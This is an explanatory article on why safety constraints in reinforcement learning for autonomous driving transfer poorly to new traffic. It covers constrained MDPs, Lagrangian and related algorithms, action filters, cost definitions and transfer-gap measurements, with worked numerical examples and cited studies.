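# Why safety constraints in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving transfer poorly to new traffic

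## How safety constraints are used in reinforcement learning for driving

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that measures danger, and the program must learn to raise its score while keeping the danger at or below a fixed limit. In autonomous driving, researchers use this second number to limit collisions, departures from the road and near misses. They usually choose the measure and the limit with a few kinds of road and traffic in mind, and cars trained this way often drive less safely in other traffic.

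*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) covers a typical problem, merging onto a busy motorway. The car controlled by the program, called the ego vehicle, comes down the slip road and has a few hundred metres to find a gap and match its speed to the traffic. Its policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to steering, acceleration and braking. Each attempt to merge is an episode, which ends when the car merges, crashes or runs out of time. At every time step, often a tenth of a second, the program receives a reward, a number that is high for progress and low for poor driving. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to a high total reward become more likely.

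A scenario consists of the road layout, the traffic and the manoeuvre. According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, most studies train only the ego vehicle and treat the surrounding cars as part of the environment. The policy therefore learns what works among those particular drivers. It learns in a simulator because an untrained policy crashes constantly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe training mostly or entirely in simulation as the normal practice.

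### Why a single reward is hard to weight

The obvious way to make the car careful is to subtract points for a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed merge earns 10 points and a crash loses *w* points. An assertive policy that pushes into short gaps completes 98% of its merges and crashes in the other 2%, so it averages 9.8 − 0.02*w*. A patient policy completes 90%, crashes in 0.1% and otherwise stops at the end of the slip road, so it averages 9 − 0.001*w*. The two tie at a penalty of about 42 points, so the assertive policy scores higher at 40 and the patient one at 45. Above 9,000, both averages are negative, and a policy that never merges scores highest with 0.

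An engineer who wants at most one crash in 200 merges cannot work out from that requirement how large the penalty for a crash should be. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) notes that in reinforcement learning generally, each penalty size defines a different learning problem, and little theory connects the penalty to the resulting safety. Real driving rewards also contain terms for speed, comfort and lane position. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the proper balance of these terms varies with region, weather and type of road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them.

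### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard alternative takes danger out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own. This is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

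subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the state at time step t (for example, the positions and speeds of the cars), and aₜ is the action the policy chooses in that state. The reward for that step is r, and c is the cost, a separate number assigned for doing something unsafe or coming close to it. Σₜ means the sum over the steps of an episode. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. E is the average over episodes, which differ because the traffic differs and because a policy may choose partly at random. The cost limit d is the highest expected total cost per episode that the constraint allows. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

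If a crash has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash, apart from the small effect of discounting. The engineer's limit of one crash in 200 merges then becomes d = 0.005. The expected cost is an average over the simulator's traffic, so a policy that meets the limit in that traffic may not meet it in other traffic.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives a full driving example. The car observes its own motion, ten points along its route, and range readings out to 50 metres, 120 for obstacles and 12 for road edges. Its reward at each step is the distance gained along the route, minus penalties for pointing the wrong way and for straying from the lane centre. Reaching the destination adds 10, and ending the episode any other way, such as by timing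 out, subtracts 5. The cost is 2 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 2 for leaving the drivable area.

### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Most algorithms for solving a CMDP turn the limit back into a penalty, but learn its size during training. They subtract λ × cost from the reward, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and repeat four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost.
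2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate C(π), and compare it with d.
3. Replace λ by λ + β(C(π) − d), or by zero if that is negative, where β is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.
4. Update the policy so as to increase J(π) − λC(π), then return to the first step.

In the merging example, let λ start at zero, β be 100 and d be 0.005, and suppose for simplicity that each update switches fully to the better of the two policies. The assertive policy is better at first. Its cost of 0.02 exceeds the limit by 0.015, so λ rises by 1.5 per round and passes 42 after 29 rounds. During those rounds, the car crashes four times as often as the limit allows. The patient policy then becomes the better one. Its cost of 0.001 is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.4 per round, and within a few rounds the assertive policy is better again.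 Training settles into roughly one assertive round for every four patient ones.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. Here it is 42 points per crash, the only value at which the two policies score equally. That value depends on how often pushing into a gap ends in a crash, and therefore on how the simulated drivers behave. After training, the car drives using only its policy, without the multiplier or the limit.

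### How the main algorithms differ

According to Li and colleagues, two general-purpose algorithms dominate recent work on driving. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from new episodes and limits how much each update can change the policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and encourages some randomness in choosing actions. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm related to PPO, explicitly bounds the distance between the old and new policies. Commonly used constrained algorithms build on these.

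- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, picks the update that most improves reward among those that stay near the current policy and keep the predicted cost within the limit.
- PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used as a benchmark, is the four-step loop with PPO as the policy update.
- SAC-Lagrangian runs the same loop with SAC, and so needs a second network that estimates future cost from stored data; *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) used this arrangement to limit a robot's falls.
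- TRPO-PID changes the rule for the multiplier, so that λ responds to the present size of the violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total.
- OnCRPO has no multiplier, and takes a step towards higher reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step towards lower cost when it is not.
- P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) adds to PPO a penalty with a fixed weight, which acts only on the part of the cost above the limit.

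The rule in TRPO-PID addresses the overshoot in the merging example. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) observes that the ordinary multiplier is a form of integral control. Because it sums past errors, it responds late and continues to affect the policy after the error has gone. TRPO-PID adds two terms that damp the resulting swings. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020), which describes the method behind OnCRPO, removes the multiplier, partly because it can take many rounds to fall back to zero after the policy has met its limit.

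P3O returns to a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the weight is at least as large as the ideal multiplier. In the merging example, any weight above 42 would work. But nobody knows that number in advance, and they also show that the possible error from using sampled data grows with the weight. In practice, they rescale the reward and cost estimates so that one weight works tolerably across tasks.

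CPO guarantees only a loose bound on how far each update can exceed the cost limit d. If the current policy is within the limit, the new policy can exceed it by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². Here δ is the permitted distance between successive policies, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400 times ε. This is a worst case, and Achiam and colleagues call the result near-constraint satisfaction.

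The best algorithm seems to depend on the traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five of the six algorithms, all but SAC-Lagrangian, on each of two collections of recorded traffic, and tested each policy on 1,000 other scenarios from the collection it was trained on. On the Waymo recordings, TRPO-PID had the lowest average cost, 1.15, but also the lowest success rate, 67%; OnCRPO had the highest cost, 2.61. On nuPlan, OnCRPO had the lowest cost, 1.56, and succeeded in 92% of scenarios. The significance tests compared versions of the same algorithm, so the ranking between algorithms is tentative.

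### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A CMDP limits only an average, so individual episodes can still be bad. In the merging example, the patient policy has a crash rate of 0.001, well under the limit of 0.005. The best constrained policy earns slightly more reward by pushing into the short gap on about 21% of occasions, chosen at random, which raises the average crash rate to exactly 0.005. This is a correct solution, since in Altman's theory the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise in this way.

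*Saute RL* (2022) reports how much cost varied between episodes in a simulated task where a small robot car drives to a goal past hazards. A PID-Lagrangian method averaged a cost of 13.72 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had 83 or more. The paper's own method, which includes the remaining cost budget in the policy's input, averaged 0.22, with a cost of zero even at the 99th percentile. These figures come from episodes during training, so some of the highest costs may have occurred before the policy settled.

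The stricter kind of constraint must hold at every time step, such as keeping a gap of at least 20 metres to the vehicle ahead. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a CMDP can express this by making any violation end the episode with a heavy penalty, but researchers more often enforce it with an action filter between the policy and the car, also called a shield or safety layer. The filter predicts what would follow from each proposed action and lets the action through if the prediction satisfies the constraint. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, often the one closest to the proposal.

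Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 22 metres behind a car travelling at 22 metres per second, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The filter predicts the gap one second ahead, assuming the leading car holds its speed. In that second the leading car covers 22 metres and the ego vehicle covers 25 + a/2 metres, where a is its acceleration, so the gap will be 19 − a/2 metres. Keeping the gap at 20 metres or more requires a ≤ −2, which defines the feasible set at this moment. The filter replaces the proposed acceleration with −2 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking in that set.

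Filters of this kind can work well when the prediction is accurate. Kushwaha and colleagues report that an early safety layer (Dalal et al., 2018) allowed no violations during training on its test tasks. They also warn that a policy trained behind a filter never encounters the situations the filter blocks, and may become too cautious. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) instead builds the restriction into learning. The program estimates the total reward that follows from each action, and excludes forbidden actions from the comparison when it updates those estimates.

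### Event costs and proxy costs

All of these methods depend on how the cost is defined. An event cost applies only when something unsafe happens. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use an event cost of 2 for a collision or for leaving the road, and the driving task in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) forbids the same two events. A proxy cost applies when there is a warning sign, such as a short gap or excessive speed.

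Event costs are unambiguous, but the events are rare once the car drives reasonably well. For example, a merging policy might crash exactly as often as the limit allows, once in 200 attempts. If each training batch holds 200 episodes, more than a third of the batches will contain no crash. After each of those batches, the Lagrangian method will lower the multiplier as though the policy were safer than the limit requires.

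Proxy costs supply a signal in nearly every episode, but the designer must choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. Two common measures are time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. For the two cars in the filter example, time to collision is 22/3, or 7.3 seconds, and headway is 22/25, or 0.88 seconds. A cost that applies when time to collision is under 3 seconds would be zero here, while one that applies when headway is under 1 second would be incurred at every step.

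### Simulators and recorded traffic

Some simulators generate traffic, while others replay recordings. *MetaDrive* (2021) can do both, generating an unlimited variety of roads and traffic by rule or loading real scenes. CARLA simulates urban streets. *Nocturne* (2022) is a benchmark made from recorded Waymo trajectories, and *V-Max* (2025) trains driving policies on both Waymo and nuPlan recordings. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) used GPUDrive to train on recorded scenes and BeamNG.tech for data on how a car handles on asphalt and ice.

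The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains over 100,000 recorded real scenes, and the highD dataset covers German motorways filmed by drone. The mix of traffic can differ between such datasets. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's samples, the Waymo scenarios averaged 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians, while the nuPlan scenarios, all from Boston, averaged 52 vehicles and 22 pedestrians. They replayed both in MetaDrive with background cars that react to the ego vehicle. In a plain replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so if it forces its way into a gap while merging, the car behind won't brake in response.

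## What can go wrong when the traffic changes

When a constrained car drives badly in unfamiliar traffic, researchers often blame the constraint. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing methods tie the constraint to the training scenarios, because they either compute cost from the car's state by a fixed rule or estimate the boundary of the feasible set from recorded demonstrations and then keep it fixed. In the paper's example, a car drives straight on beside a neighbour that is also going straight, then does much the same beside one that is about to turn. A poor constraint could explain this behaviour, but so could a policy that has never learned to recognise a turning car, whatever its constraint.

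Three kinds of failure can occur when traffic changes. In a specification failure, the car obeys the constraint but is still unsafe. In a compliance failure, the constraint still describes safe driving, but the policy violates it. In a feasibility failure, no useful action satisfies the constraint, so the car stops or its action filter has no action to return.

All three can happen to a car that learned to keep its distance on a motorway and then comes to a junction without traffic lights. Suppose its constraint is to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front, as National Highways, which runs England's motorways, urges drivers to do. Training assigns a cost of 1 to every time step with a headway under two seconds. At the junction, the car must cross a main road whose traffic has priority.

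### Obeying the rule and crashing

The ego vehicle waits at the stop line and needs to travel 12 metres to clear the lane it is crossing. This takes 3.1 seconds at an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. A car on the main road is 35 metres away at 50 km/h and will arrive in 2.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle sets off now, the two collide. The cost is zero until the moment of impact, because headway applies only to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and there is none.

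Time to collision does little better. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) restricts it to one car following another and calls its results at intersections unusable. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, allows a more general definition, the time until the predicted paths of two vehicles meet, but considers it much less valid at intersections under most prediction methods. For example, a method that assumes constant speed predicts that a car waiting at a stop line will stay there, so the car's time to collision with everything on the main road is infinite until it starts to move.

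For unsignalized intersections, traffic engineers use a different quantity, the critical gap. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) describes the classical model, in which a driver on the minor road accepts any gap between main-road vehicles longer than the critical gap and rejects any shorter one. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Mertens, Ruof and colleagues, 2024) puts the critical gap at about 6 seconds for crossing and 4 seconds for merging. Applying the motorway's two-second rule to crossing traffic would therefore still be unsafe.

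The right number also depends on the car and the manoeuvre. TxDOT's *13.5.2 Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road*, part of the Texas road design manual, uses 7.5 seconds for a car turning left from a standstill onto a two-lane highway and 11.5 seconds for a combination truck. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites observations of 1,573 left turns in California, where 15% of the gaps that drivers accepted were 4.1 seconds or less. The paper also simulated an automated car at a junction with traffic lights, where it still had to judge a gap in oncoming traffic, and the car collided with that traffic whenever the gap was under 5 seconds. Mertens and colleagues add that a fixed critical gap holds only where drivers start from a stop, since a car that is already moving may need more or less time.

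A tester can't detect a specification failure from the cost, because the cost itself is wrongly defined. Collisions have to be counted separately, and so do near misses, using a measure such as post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the next entering it. If the main-road car had started 50 metres away, it would have reached the crossing point after 3.6 seconds, half a second after the ego vehicle left, and the headway rule would again have recorded nothing.

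An event cost such as Keswani and Bhattacharyya's largely avoids this problem because it counts crashes directly. When their policies have a higher cost on new traffic, a compliance failure is the more likely explanation.

### Breaking a rule that still fits

Suppose the ego vehicle has safely joined the main road and is travelling at 14 metres per second, 28 metres behind another car. Its headway is two seconds, and the motorway rule fits the situation again. The car ahead then brakes at 4 metres per second squared to turn off. Leading cars seldom braked this hard in training, and the policy learned to respond by slowing at 1 metre per second squared. After three seconds, the leading car is travelling at 2 metres per second and the ego vehicle at 11. The gap has shrunk to 14.5 metres and the headway to 1.3 seconds.

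The rule correctly identified the danger, so a better definition of it would not have helped. The policy had too little experience of cars that brake for junctions. A tester can detect this failure by running the policy on the new traffic and comparing its average cost with the limit.

Real crashes may involve more than one failure, and the order of events helps to separate them. If the cost rises for several steps before a collision, the constraint detected the danger but the policy responded badly. The constraint failed to detect the danger if the cost stays at zero until the impact.

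### When no useful action is left

The engineer might respond to the first crash by requiring a gap of 7.5 seconds before the car may cross. Whether the car can then make progress depends on the traffic. If main-road cars arrive independently at random, at a rate of *q* per second, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is

(e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*

With 720 cars an hour, the average wait for a 7.5-second gap is about 10 seconds. Doubling the traffic raises it to 40 seconds, and tripling it raises it to 141. In a test that ends each episode after a minute, the car would satisfy the safety constraint every time but usually fail to cross the busiest road.

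Mertens and colleagues met a version of this problem in recorded traffic from a junction in Aachen. The recording showed only 35 metres of the main road on each side, so vehicles reached the junction about 2.5 seconds after coming into view. A cautious driver model would have had to allow for another car just outside the picture, and no gap would ever have been long enough, so the team extended the recorded paths six seconds into the past. A car with a sensing range of 50 metres, like the one Keswani and Bhattacharyya simulated, would have similar trouble on a 50 km/h road, because it would detect approaching traffic only 3.6 seconds away, which is less than even the critical gap for merging.

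Learning can produce the same standstill. When Mertens and colleagues trained a driver model with large penalties for collisions, the policy would brake to a halt and stay there unless they intervened. They added a penalty for driving below a minimum speed, set low enough that the car could still stop for a stop line or a car ahead by braking at a comfortable 1 metre per second squared. At 50 metres from the stop line, this minimum is 10 metres per second.

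An action filter fails more abruptly. The filter in the earlier motorway example kept a gap of at least 20 metres. Near the junction, the ego vehicle rolls up behind a queue and is 12 metres from the last stationary car. Even an instant stop would leave the gap at 12 metres, so reversing is the only action left in the feasible set. The safety argument in Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) explicitly assumes that some admissible action exists or the car has a feasible fallback. If a boundary is too tight but still allows some actions, the car gives up reward it could safely have earned, as Rong and colleagues note.

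A car that never leaves the stop line has no collisions and no cost, so this failure looks like success on both safety measures. The completion rate shows the failure, especially if the tester separates episodes that ran out of time from those that ended in a crash. If the car uses a filter, the tester can also log how often the feasible set was empty and what the car did in those cases.

### Constraints that are out of date or arrive late

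Instead of keeping one fixed constraint, a car could switch rules as it leaves the motorway, but it would have to switch in time. Tomashevskiy distinguishes two ways a constraint can fail when conditions change during a drive. The policy may satisfy a constraint that no longer describes safe driving, or the car may switch to the right constraint too late to act on it. In his account, the goal of avoiding collisions can stay the same while the concrete rules that serve it have to change.

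The car that pulls out with a zero headway cost is obeying an out-of-date constraint, so this is a specification failure that begins partway through the drive. A correct constraint that takes effect too late causes a different failure. Suppose the ego vehicle comes down the slip road at 20 metres per second and must stop at the line. If the junction rule takes effect 60 metres before the line, braking at 3.3 metres per second squared is enough. If it takes effect at 30 metres, the car needs 6.7. A filter that assumes a maximum of 4, the figure Mertens and colleagues use for full braking, then has an empty feasible set, although the car could easily have satisfied the rule two seconds earlier.

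A late constraint can also lead to a compliance failure if an adequate action exists but the policy needs more experience before choosing it. Tomashevskiy therefore compares how fast the traffic is changing with how fast the car can adapt. He considers the transition often the most dangerous period, and an average over a whole drive can hide that danger. Suppose a car incurs all its cost in the five seconds after each change. Over a ten-minute drive with two changes, its average cost per second is one-sixtieth of the average during those intervals. Plotting cost against the time since the last change would make the problem visible.

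### Separating traffic from sensors and simulators

A policy can also fail when its sensor readings change but the traffic doesn't. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested their policies on Waymo scenarios, the kind used in training, but added random noise to the simulated range readings. The CPO-trained policy's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise. The other drivers and the definition of cost were unchanged, so this result doesn't show whether the constraint suits other traffic.

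Moving from a simulator to a road also changes things such as how the brakes respond and how long a decision takes to have an effect. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) treat limited perception and the lack of real-world tests as separate problems from poor transfer between scenarios. They also warn that simulations overestimate the margin of safety when they ignore errors in carrying out steering and braking commands. A car might therefore break its constraint on a real motorway even if the traffic exactly matched the simulation.

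To isolate the effect of traffic, a test has to keep the car, its sensors and the simulator the same. Some experiments change one of these along with the traffic. Tomashevskiy's contexts, for example, combine traffic density and other drivers' aggressiveness with the level of sensor noise, so a rise in violations when the context changes may be due to the noise.

### Two transfer gaps and a missing comparison

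Researchers measure the loss from new traffic in two ways. Let C(A→B) be the average cost of a policy trained on traffic A and tested on traffic B. The first gap follows one policy from familiar to unfamiliar traffic:

C(A→B) − C(A→A)

The second compares two policies on the same test, one trained elsewhere and one trained on the kind of traffic it now faces:

C(A→B) − C(B→B)

The two measures can disagree about whether a policy's cost rises or falls in new traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's CPO policy trained on nuPlan had an average cost of 3.26 on nuPlan and 2.12 on Waymo, so by the first measure its cost fell by 1.14. A CPO policy trained on Waymo had a cost of 2.00 there, so by the second measure the nuPlan policy was worse by 0.12. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, given how widely costs varied across the 1,000 test scenarios.

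The first gap mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with the difficulty of the test. A busy junction may be more dangerous than a motorway for every policy, including one trained at junctions. The second gap controls for that difficulty, but if the policy trained on B learned badly, the transferred policy will look good by comparison.

Policies without constraints also lose performance in new traffic, so neither gap shows that constraints are at fault. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers on driving in the CARLA simulator and found that most of the methods had no explicit safety mechanism. Yet they report that manoeuvres learned for one junction or speed profile rarely carry over to unfamiliar traffic or road shapes. They also cite a concern that too many handcrafted constraints could cause overfitting, but this needs to be tested separately.

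Testing whether a constrained policy transfers worse requires training a second policy with the same algorithm, observations and scenarios but no constraint, measuring its cost in the same way, and comparing how far each falls short of a counterpart trained in the new traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policies trained at junctions crash in 0.5% of crossings with a constraint and 2% without, while policies trained on motorways crash at the same junctions in 2% of crossings with a constraint and 6% without. The constrained policy has the smaller gap in percentage points (1.5 against 4) but the larger gap as a ratio, with four times the crash rate of its junction-trained counterpart against three times for the unconstrained policy. Of the two motorway-trained policies, the constrained one is still safer. Anyone claiming that constraints transfer worse therefore has to specify whether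 they are comparing differences or ratios.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained no unconstrained policy, so the transfer gaps they measured cannot show whether constrained policies transfer worse than unconstrained ones. Tomashevskiy included an unconstrained policy, but his main comparison covers only strongly changing traffic. His results can be used to rank the policies in that traffic, but calculating a transfer gap also requires each policy's violations in familiar traffic.

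## Why costs, limits and penalties fit the traffic they were tuned on

The training traffic affects every part of a CMDP constraint: the cost function, the limit and, in most algorithms, the Lagrange multiplier. The motorway rule failed at the junction because of its cost function, but a constraint with a sound cost function can still fail in new traffic because of its limit or multiplier.

### A limit on an average over scenarios

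Suppose 90% of a car's training episodes consist of following other cars, at an average cost of 0.5, and 10% are unprotected turns across oncoming traffic, at an average cost of 5. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95, which is within a limit of 1. In a district where half the episodes are turns, the same policy averages 2.75, although it drives each scenario as before. Even a rise in the share of turns from 10% to 12% would exceed the limit.

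Training tends to leave little room for such a rise. Taking more risk usually brings more reward, so the best constrained policy takes as much risk as the limit allows. In this example, the policy could use its remaining 0.05 to make turns slightly earlier.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar spread between scenarios. They trained policies in MetaDrive on 20 randomly assembled road maps, with a cost of 1 for each collision or lane departure. They ran four methods 50 times in each of four difficult scenarios: unconstrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, their own method (LSTC), and Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), which uses a single fixed penalty weight. These were the average costs per episode:

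| Scenario | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | LSTC | EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining from a ramp | 3.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Sharp left turn | 3.70 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Roundabout | 4.70 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Intersection | 1.32 | 1.82 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

LSTC's average cost is 0.42 when the four scenarios are weighted equally. It would be 0.11 if 90% of episodes were ramps and 10% were roundabouts, and 0.79 if those shares were reversed. The constraint's benefit also varies by scenario. Compared with PPO, LSTC almost eliminated cost on ramps but only halved it at intersections. These comparisons are rough, because LSTC's ramp cost comes from a single event in 50 episodes. The paper also reports the same PPO-Lagrangian cost for three scenarios, which may be a misprint.

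There is a general bound on how much the average can change. Let pᵢ be the share of scenario i in training, qᵢ its share in the new traffic, and Cᵢ the policy's expected cost in that scenario. Then

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ (C_max − C_min) × TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

C_max and C_min are the highest and lowest of the expected costs Cᵢ. TV is the total variation distance, the share of episodes that would have to switch scenario to turn the old mix into the new one. Each switch changes an episode's expected cost by at most C_max − C_min. In the invented example, 40% of episodes switch from following to turning and C_max − C_min is 4.5, so the bound is 1.8, which equals the rise from 0.95 to 2.75.

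*CODA* (2023), a paper on prediction from data that drift over time, uses the same property of total variation distance to bound the change in an average. *CORMA* (2026) derives related bounds for policies learned from stored data under several constraints, with a separate bound on each constraint's expected cumulative cost.

The bound is useful only if the tester knows the cost in every scenario of the new traffic, including kinds absent from training. When the limit is strict, even a rare new scenario can use it up. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained cars with a cost of 10 for a crash and a limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows about one crash in 1,000 episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contained a new kind of scenario in which the car always crashed, those crashes alone would use up the limit.

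The bound also assumes that the cost within each scenario stays the same. If it changes from Cᵢ to Cᵢ′, the total change has two parts:

Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)Cᵢ + Σᵢ qᵢ(Cᵢ′ − Cᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of driving worse, or facing harder traffic, within the scenarios. Suppose the cost of a turn is 7 in the new district instead of 5, because oncoming drivers leave shorter gaps. The average cost then rises by 2.8 to 3.75, with 1.8 of the increase due to the new mix and 1 due to the harder turns. A tester can separate these effects by reporting the cost of each scenario, but not from the overall average alone.

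An engineer could remove the effect of the mix by setting a separate limit for each scenario. If the car's expected cost were at most 1 in following and at most 1 in turning, no mixture of the two could average more than 1. This would require a label for every training episode and a multiplier for every label, and it would not limit the cost in scenarios that have no label.

Episode length also matters, because the limit applies to a whole episode. In the main test by Hu and colleagues, which used complete roads instead of single scenarios, unconstrained PPO averaged a cost of 15.25, over three times its cost at roundabouts. The longer roads presumably gave it more chances to crash, but they also had simulated accidents on them.

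Algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SAC-Lagrangian, include episode length explicitly. Their cost estimates discount the future, so Li, Kooij and Spaan convert the limit per episode, d_ep, into a limit on the discounted estimate:

d = d_ep × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of steps in an episode. With the paper's driving settings of T = 240 and γ = 0.975, a limit of 0.01 per episode becomes 0.0017. Doubling the episode length would halve the converted limit. A policy that just meets its per-episode limit on one-minute drives would therefore probably exceed it on two-minute drives through the same traffic.

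### One exchange rate for every scenario

The multiplier λ sets how the policy trades progress against risk. During training, the policy accepts one more unit of expected cost only if it gains at least λ points of reward. In the earlier merging example, with a limit of one crash in 200 merges, λ settled at 42 points per crash, and the best policy pushed into short gaps about 21% of the time.

Suppose the car then moves to denser traffic. Pushing in now succeeds in 95% of merges and crashes in 5%, while waiting succeeds in 70% and crashes in 0.2%. If the policy still pushes in 21% of the time, it crashes in 1.2% of merges, more than twice the limit. To meet the limit, it should push in only about 6% of the time. A completed merge still earns 10 points, so pushing in is worth 9.5 − 0.05λ and waiting is worth 7 − 0.002λ. These are equal at a rate of 52. Training in the new traffic would find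 that rate, but the policy can't update it once training has ended.

Keeping the multiplier after training wouldn't help much by itself. With the old multiplier of 42, pushing in is worth 7.4 points in the dense traffic and waiting is worth 6.9, so a car that recalculated its choice would always push in and crash in 5% of merges. It would need a new multiplier as well as new estimates of what each action leads to.

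A single rate, λ, also affects how the car divides its risk between scenarios. Suppose that in the mixture, closing up behind another car earns 2 points of reward per unit of extra cost, while turning early earns 8. With λ at 5, the best policy keeps its distance when following and takes its risks at turns. This policy is a correct solution of the CMDP because it obtains the most reward for the permitted average cost. But it puts the danger in turns, which were rare in training, so the car becomes much less safe where turns are common.

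Some algorithms let the multiplier vary with the state. According to Hu and colleagues, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) does this, and EPO replaces those multipliers with one fixed weight. On 20 road maps not used in training, FAC had an average cost of 3.29 and completed 68% of its drives, while EPO had an average cost of 4.29 and completed 73%. The state-dependent multipliers may have reduced both cost and progress, but the results varied too much between groups of test drives to be sure.

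EPO completed 94% of the ramp episodes but only 52% of the sharp left turns, where it often left the lane to avoid other vehicles. The single weight can't fully explain this gap, because LSTC also applies the same multipliers in every state and completed all its episodes in both scenarios.

A multiplier may also never settle on a value. If the policy's cost stays above the limit, the multiplier rises at every update, and its final value depends on when training stops. Li, Kooij and Spaan chose a limit close to zero so that their cars would keep reducing cost. They tested three scenarios in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. In 2,000 test episodes per scenario, their method had 12 collisions at an intersection, 21 at a T-junction and 99 when overtaking on a highway. Collisions alone put its average cost at 6, 10 and 50 times the limit.

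The simulator partly explains the high figure for overtaking. Vehicles in SMARTS change lanes instantly and without signalling, so the ego vehicle gets no warning. A limit that a car could meet among drivers who signal may be impossible to meet in this traffic, however well the algorithm works.

### The case for constraints as a way to avoid tuning

*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on lane keeping, presents constraints as a remedy for excessive tuning to particular scenarios. The usual practice is to add up weighted terms for distance, lane position and collisions. Engineers typically find the weights by searching through many combinations for each scenario, which takes a long time in a detailed simulator. *CRLLK* instead proposes setting limits and letting training find the weights.

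The reward at each step is the distance travelled. One cost is the distance from the centre of the lane, averaged over the episode, and the other is 1 for each step with a collision, summed over the episode. Each cost has its own limit and multiplier, so the policy learns from the combined score

reward − λ₁ × lane deviation − λ₂ × collision

This is a conventional weighted reward in which training adjusts the weights. The limits are easier to choose than the weights because they have a physical meaning. For example, a limit of 0.5 on lane deviation means an average of 5 centimetres from the centre. A designer could reasonably set that limit without knowing anything about the road, but could not set a penalty per centimetre the same way.

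Gao and colleagues tested the method on Duckietown, a platform with small robot cars and model roads. They compared it with PPO using a fixed reward on a small loop, over 100 test episodes and two training runs. They tried the method with a short list of possible actions and with continuous control.

| | Lane deviation (limit 0.5) | Collision cost (limit 0.02) | Distance reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
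| Constrained, listed actions | 0.66 | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| PPO, listed actions | 0.99 | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Constrained, continuous | 0.31 | 0.05 | 62.4 |
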